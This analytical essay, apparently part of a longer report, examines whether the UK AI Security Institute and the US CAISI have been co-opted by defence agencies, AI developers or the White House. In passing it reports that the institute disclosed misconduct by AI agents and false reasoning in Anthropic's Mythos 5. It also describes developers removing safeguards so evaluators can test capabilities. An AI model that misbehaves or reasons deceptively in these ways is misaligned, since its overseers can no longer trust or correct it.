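How defence agencies use the test results would distinguish the co-option thesis from simple continuity. The thesis would gain strong support if an agency approved a system because it had done well on capability tests, without assessing it for the intended task. Treating those tests as one input to a full assessment would count against the thesis. Khlaaf and West do not identify a military system approved on the basis of either institute's tests, and Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had left such evaluations to the agencies themselves.

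## How close are the two bodies to AI companies and defence agencies?

"Co-option" can mean that a testing body has come to serve defence agencies, the companies whose models it tests, or the politicians who oversee it. Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with the first two, arguing that developers' loose use of "safety" helps armed forces adopt AI. The British institute and the American centre have ties to all three groups, but it is much harder to show that these ties have changed their findings.

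### The defence partnership in Britain

AI Now published a statement by Heidy Khlaaf on the day of the British renaming. She interpreted the institute's partnership with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, as a turn towards "frontier AI use within the defense and national security apparatus" (Khlaaf, 2025). Major AI companies had recently announced plans to use their models this way. Khlaaf thought such uses were dangerous because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the models and extract sensitive training data.

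She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give the systems "a clean chit", or clean bill of health, before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships", of the kind engineers use for safety-critical systems.

The UK government had described a narrower purpose, "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". Kyle later wrote that the institute and Dstl were working on dual-use scientific capabilities. A Dstl chemist might, for example, help the institute judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. Such work examines what an enemy could do with AI, whereas Khlaaf was worried about work such as deciding whether a model summarises intelligence reports reliably enough for a commander to act on them.

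The official wording does not quite rule out the second job, because the risks of frontier AI could include risks from the armed forces using it themselves. But Khlaaf's interpretation went well beyond what ministers had announced. The other security partners they named were the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, which later helped the institute build its hardest cyber range. Judging by their names, both seem more concerned with protecting against attacks than with helping soldiers adopt AI.

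The two bodies' published assessments of Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measure what the models can do, how they behave or how easily someone can misuse them. None of them judges a model fit for military use, which would be the best evidence for the co-option thesis. Either body could have given a favourable opinion in secret, and a defence official could have treated a good test result as approval. But without an example, this part of the thesis remains unproven for both bodies.

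### An intelligence official in charge

In October 2025, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* revealed that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, had replaced Oliver Ilott as head of the British institute in September. The institute confirmed this only after Transformer asked. Transformer expected Beaumont to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, called the appointment a step "toward security and defense and away from safety".

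Beaumont's career gave some grounds for this. Before running the body that tested AI, he had studied AI threats at GCHQ but had also worked to "accelerate responsible AI adoption" across the intelligence community, according to *Interim Director*, his official UK government biography. He had advised on defence policy in both London and Washington.

The institute's work under Beaumont does not fit Hersey's prediction very well. It published its persuasion research in *Science*, measured how much AI helps office workers, and increased its fund for alignment research to £27 million. An intelligence agency would probably not have chosen these priorities. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont then returned to GCHQ and that his successor, Henry de Zoete, was a long-standing government adviser who had helped set up the institute.

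The UK institute's close tie to GCHQ predates the renaming. GCHQ's director sat on the taskforce's first advisory board in 2023, so Beaumont's year in charge is weak evidence that the renaming brought the institute under the control of the intelligence agencies.

### Classified tests and models without safeguards

The American centre has moved closer to defence agencies since its renaming. On 5 May 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, it announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

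The agreements support testing in classified settings, whereas Lutnick's task list of June 2025 mentioned only unclassified tests. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Its founding members included the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA).

Developers also often give the centre models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can test what the models are able to do. If an ordinary model refuses a request to write malware, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could have written the malware. That matters because a criminal could find a way around the safeguard, or a foreign state could steal the model's weights.

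However, an NSA official who sees an unguarded model break into a simulated network learns both how much it would help a foreign hacker and how useful it might be to the NSA. This is probably the most plausible way for the centre's tests to encourage military adoption, even if everyone involved meant only to measure a threat. NIST does not explain what other agencies may do with the results, and it does not mention using them to judge a model's value to an agency.

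The Commerce Department soon removed its announcement of the three agreements. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported that on 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the centre's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered her questions. NIST had published the main terms itself, so the deletion made the arrangement look more secretive than it was. The testing continued, according to Transformer's sources.

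### Partners and former employers

Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the British institute's new name. The government's Sovereign AI unit had negotiated the agreement, which covered the use of AI in public services and scientific research rather than testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he looked forward to exploring how Claude, the company's AI assistant, could help government agencies, and promised to keep working with the institute on evaluations.

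Ministers therefore wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were dangerous and also wanted the company's help with economic growth. They gave these jobs to separate units, much as they had planned in 2023. This separation falls short of the insulation Khlaaf asked for, because a minister who hopes for more such agreements may not welcome a damaging test result.

The UK AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models it examines. It says its work includes "collaborating with top AI companies to improve their safety and security". Some collaboration is necessary, since a tester who finds a serious flaw should normally tell the developer before telling the public. But joint research also gives the institute's staff a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

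Both bodies employ former employees of AI developers. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, used to be OpenAI's governance lead. In August 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser and began splitting her time between the two jobs. According to Transformer, the US centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on model alignment and later sat on the British taskforce's advisory board.

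Such appointments would be hard to avoid, because much of the expertise in frontier models is inside the companies that make them. Former employees may bring their old colleagues' assumptions and the vocabulary that Khlaaf and West criticise. They may also know better than an outsider where a company's tests are weak.

The American centre also has a company helping to write its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. For a centre with so little money, this is a cheap way to get a specialised test. But the British taskforce argued in 2023 that a neutral third party should develop such tests, and Scale AI is not entirely neutral, because it supplies data to AI developers.

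### Can the testers afford to annoy a company?

The British institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for a law to change this. The committee's report, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. The MPs also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, which is almost the same complaint that Khlaaf and West had made.

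The committee proposed a regulator separate from the institute, with powers to demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a model's release. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. Khlaaf and West similarly want experts to estimate a risk and accountable representatives to decide whether to tolerate it.

Ministers have been more cautious. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August that he would consider a law requiring testing before deployment if it helped keep the public safe, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He said he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. The mechanism matters, though, because an institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to go easy on them.

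The institute's publications suggest that it has mostly resisted this temptation, since an institute afraid of losing access would probably not have released them. It disclosed misconduct by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and in October it published its analysis of Mythos 5's false reasoning. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute.

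Some unflattering results are better evidence of the institute's independence than others. Companies benefit when the institute finds a flaw in a safeguard, because they can fix it before a criminal uses it. A finding that a model is very good at hacking may even help the company sell it. The findings about agents' misconduct are better evidence, because it is hard to see what Anthropic gained from them.

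There is less evidence about the American centre. Most of its published assessments are of Chinese models, so it has had few opportunities to embarrass an American developer in public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents do not include its findings. This could be because it is too gentle with American companies, but it could also be because of private reporting or White House restrictions. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might do this because it expects easy treatment, or because it wants competent testing of its own and its rivals' models.

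The Associated Press also quotes Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, who asks what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. Hiring outsiders would not solve the problem of access, because the companies can limit what private evaluators see or stop using them.

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the limits the company sets on military use of its models, which complicates the idea that developers and the armed forces have a common interest. A company that wanted to ease military adoption on any terms would have had little reason to defend such limits. The US administration's antipathy to Anthropic may also have contributed to the removal of Collin Burns, according to Transformer. The dispute does not refute the co-option thesis, because Anthropic is only one company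 and can restrict some military uses while accepting others. But it makes it less likely that the Pentagon and the leading developers were jointly directing the centre, at least in that period.

### Seventeen days without priority access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request showed that the institute's access to models depended on the White House's consent as well as the companies'. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports the request, citing Politico. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

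An unnamed American official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. This is a reasonable concern if a new model can find unknown flaws in software governments use. The official also said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the Americans had finished with that model first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

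The known gap in the institute's access was Mythos 5.1. In a letter quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", and that it was in daily conversation with the company. A restriction on all foreign organisations is a better explanation for Anthropic's decision than punishment for the institute's disclosure about Mythos 5 in August.

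Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute got its access back after 17 days. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* credits lobbying by Narayan for this. In a speech on 12 October, he said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the developers.

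The White House could presumably make the same request again. The law the MPs want would help only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if Washington forbade an American company to hand over a model, the company might not sell it there.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it develop Inspect, its free evaluation software, into an industry standard. Other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States. They also want the institute to help set requirements for British companies that check AI systems, especially those used in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate. The institute would also become partly a promoter of British business.

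### The White House and its own centre

In the American case, there is more evidence of control by the White House than of the other two kinds of co-option. White House officials removed one director within days, reportedly stopped the centre from publishing model assessments, and asked its staff to report to them informally. These reports rely partly on unnamed sources, but several news organisations have described the same pattern.

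Despite the control over its publications, the centre has issued guidance since its second renaming on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating AI. NIST lists this guidance among its news. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. Officials may have had less reason to hold the guidance back because general advice does not embarrass any particular company.

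The White House may also be bringing the centre closer to defence agencies. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his new Super Intelligence Force and appointed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to it. The Associated Press does not report that the centre answers to this group. If the centre ever does answer to it, it will be hard to tell whether the centre's instructions come from the president's political staff or from people who want AI for the armed forces.

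The British institute is close to its head of government too, partly through Leung's second job. Ministers have also told it what not to study, as Kyle did with bias. But when its directors wrote to Andy Burnham in November 2026 to warn that AI might outpace human control, he had them publish the letter. The White House, by contrast, reportedly used its influence to keep the US centre's assessments from the public.
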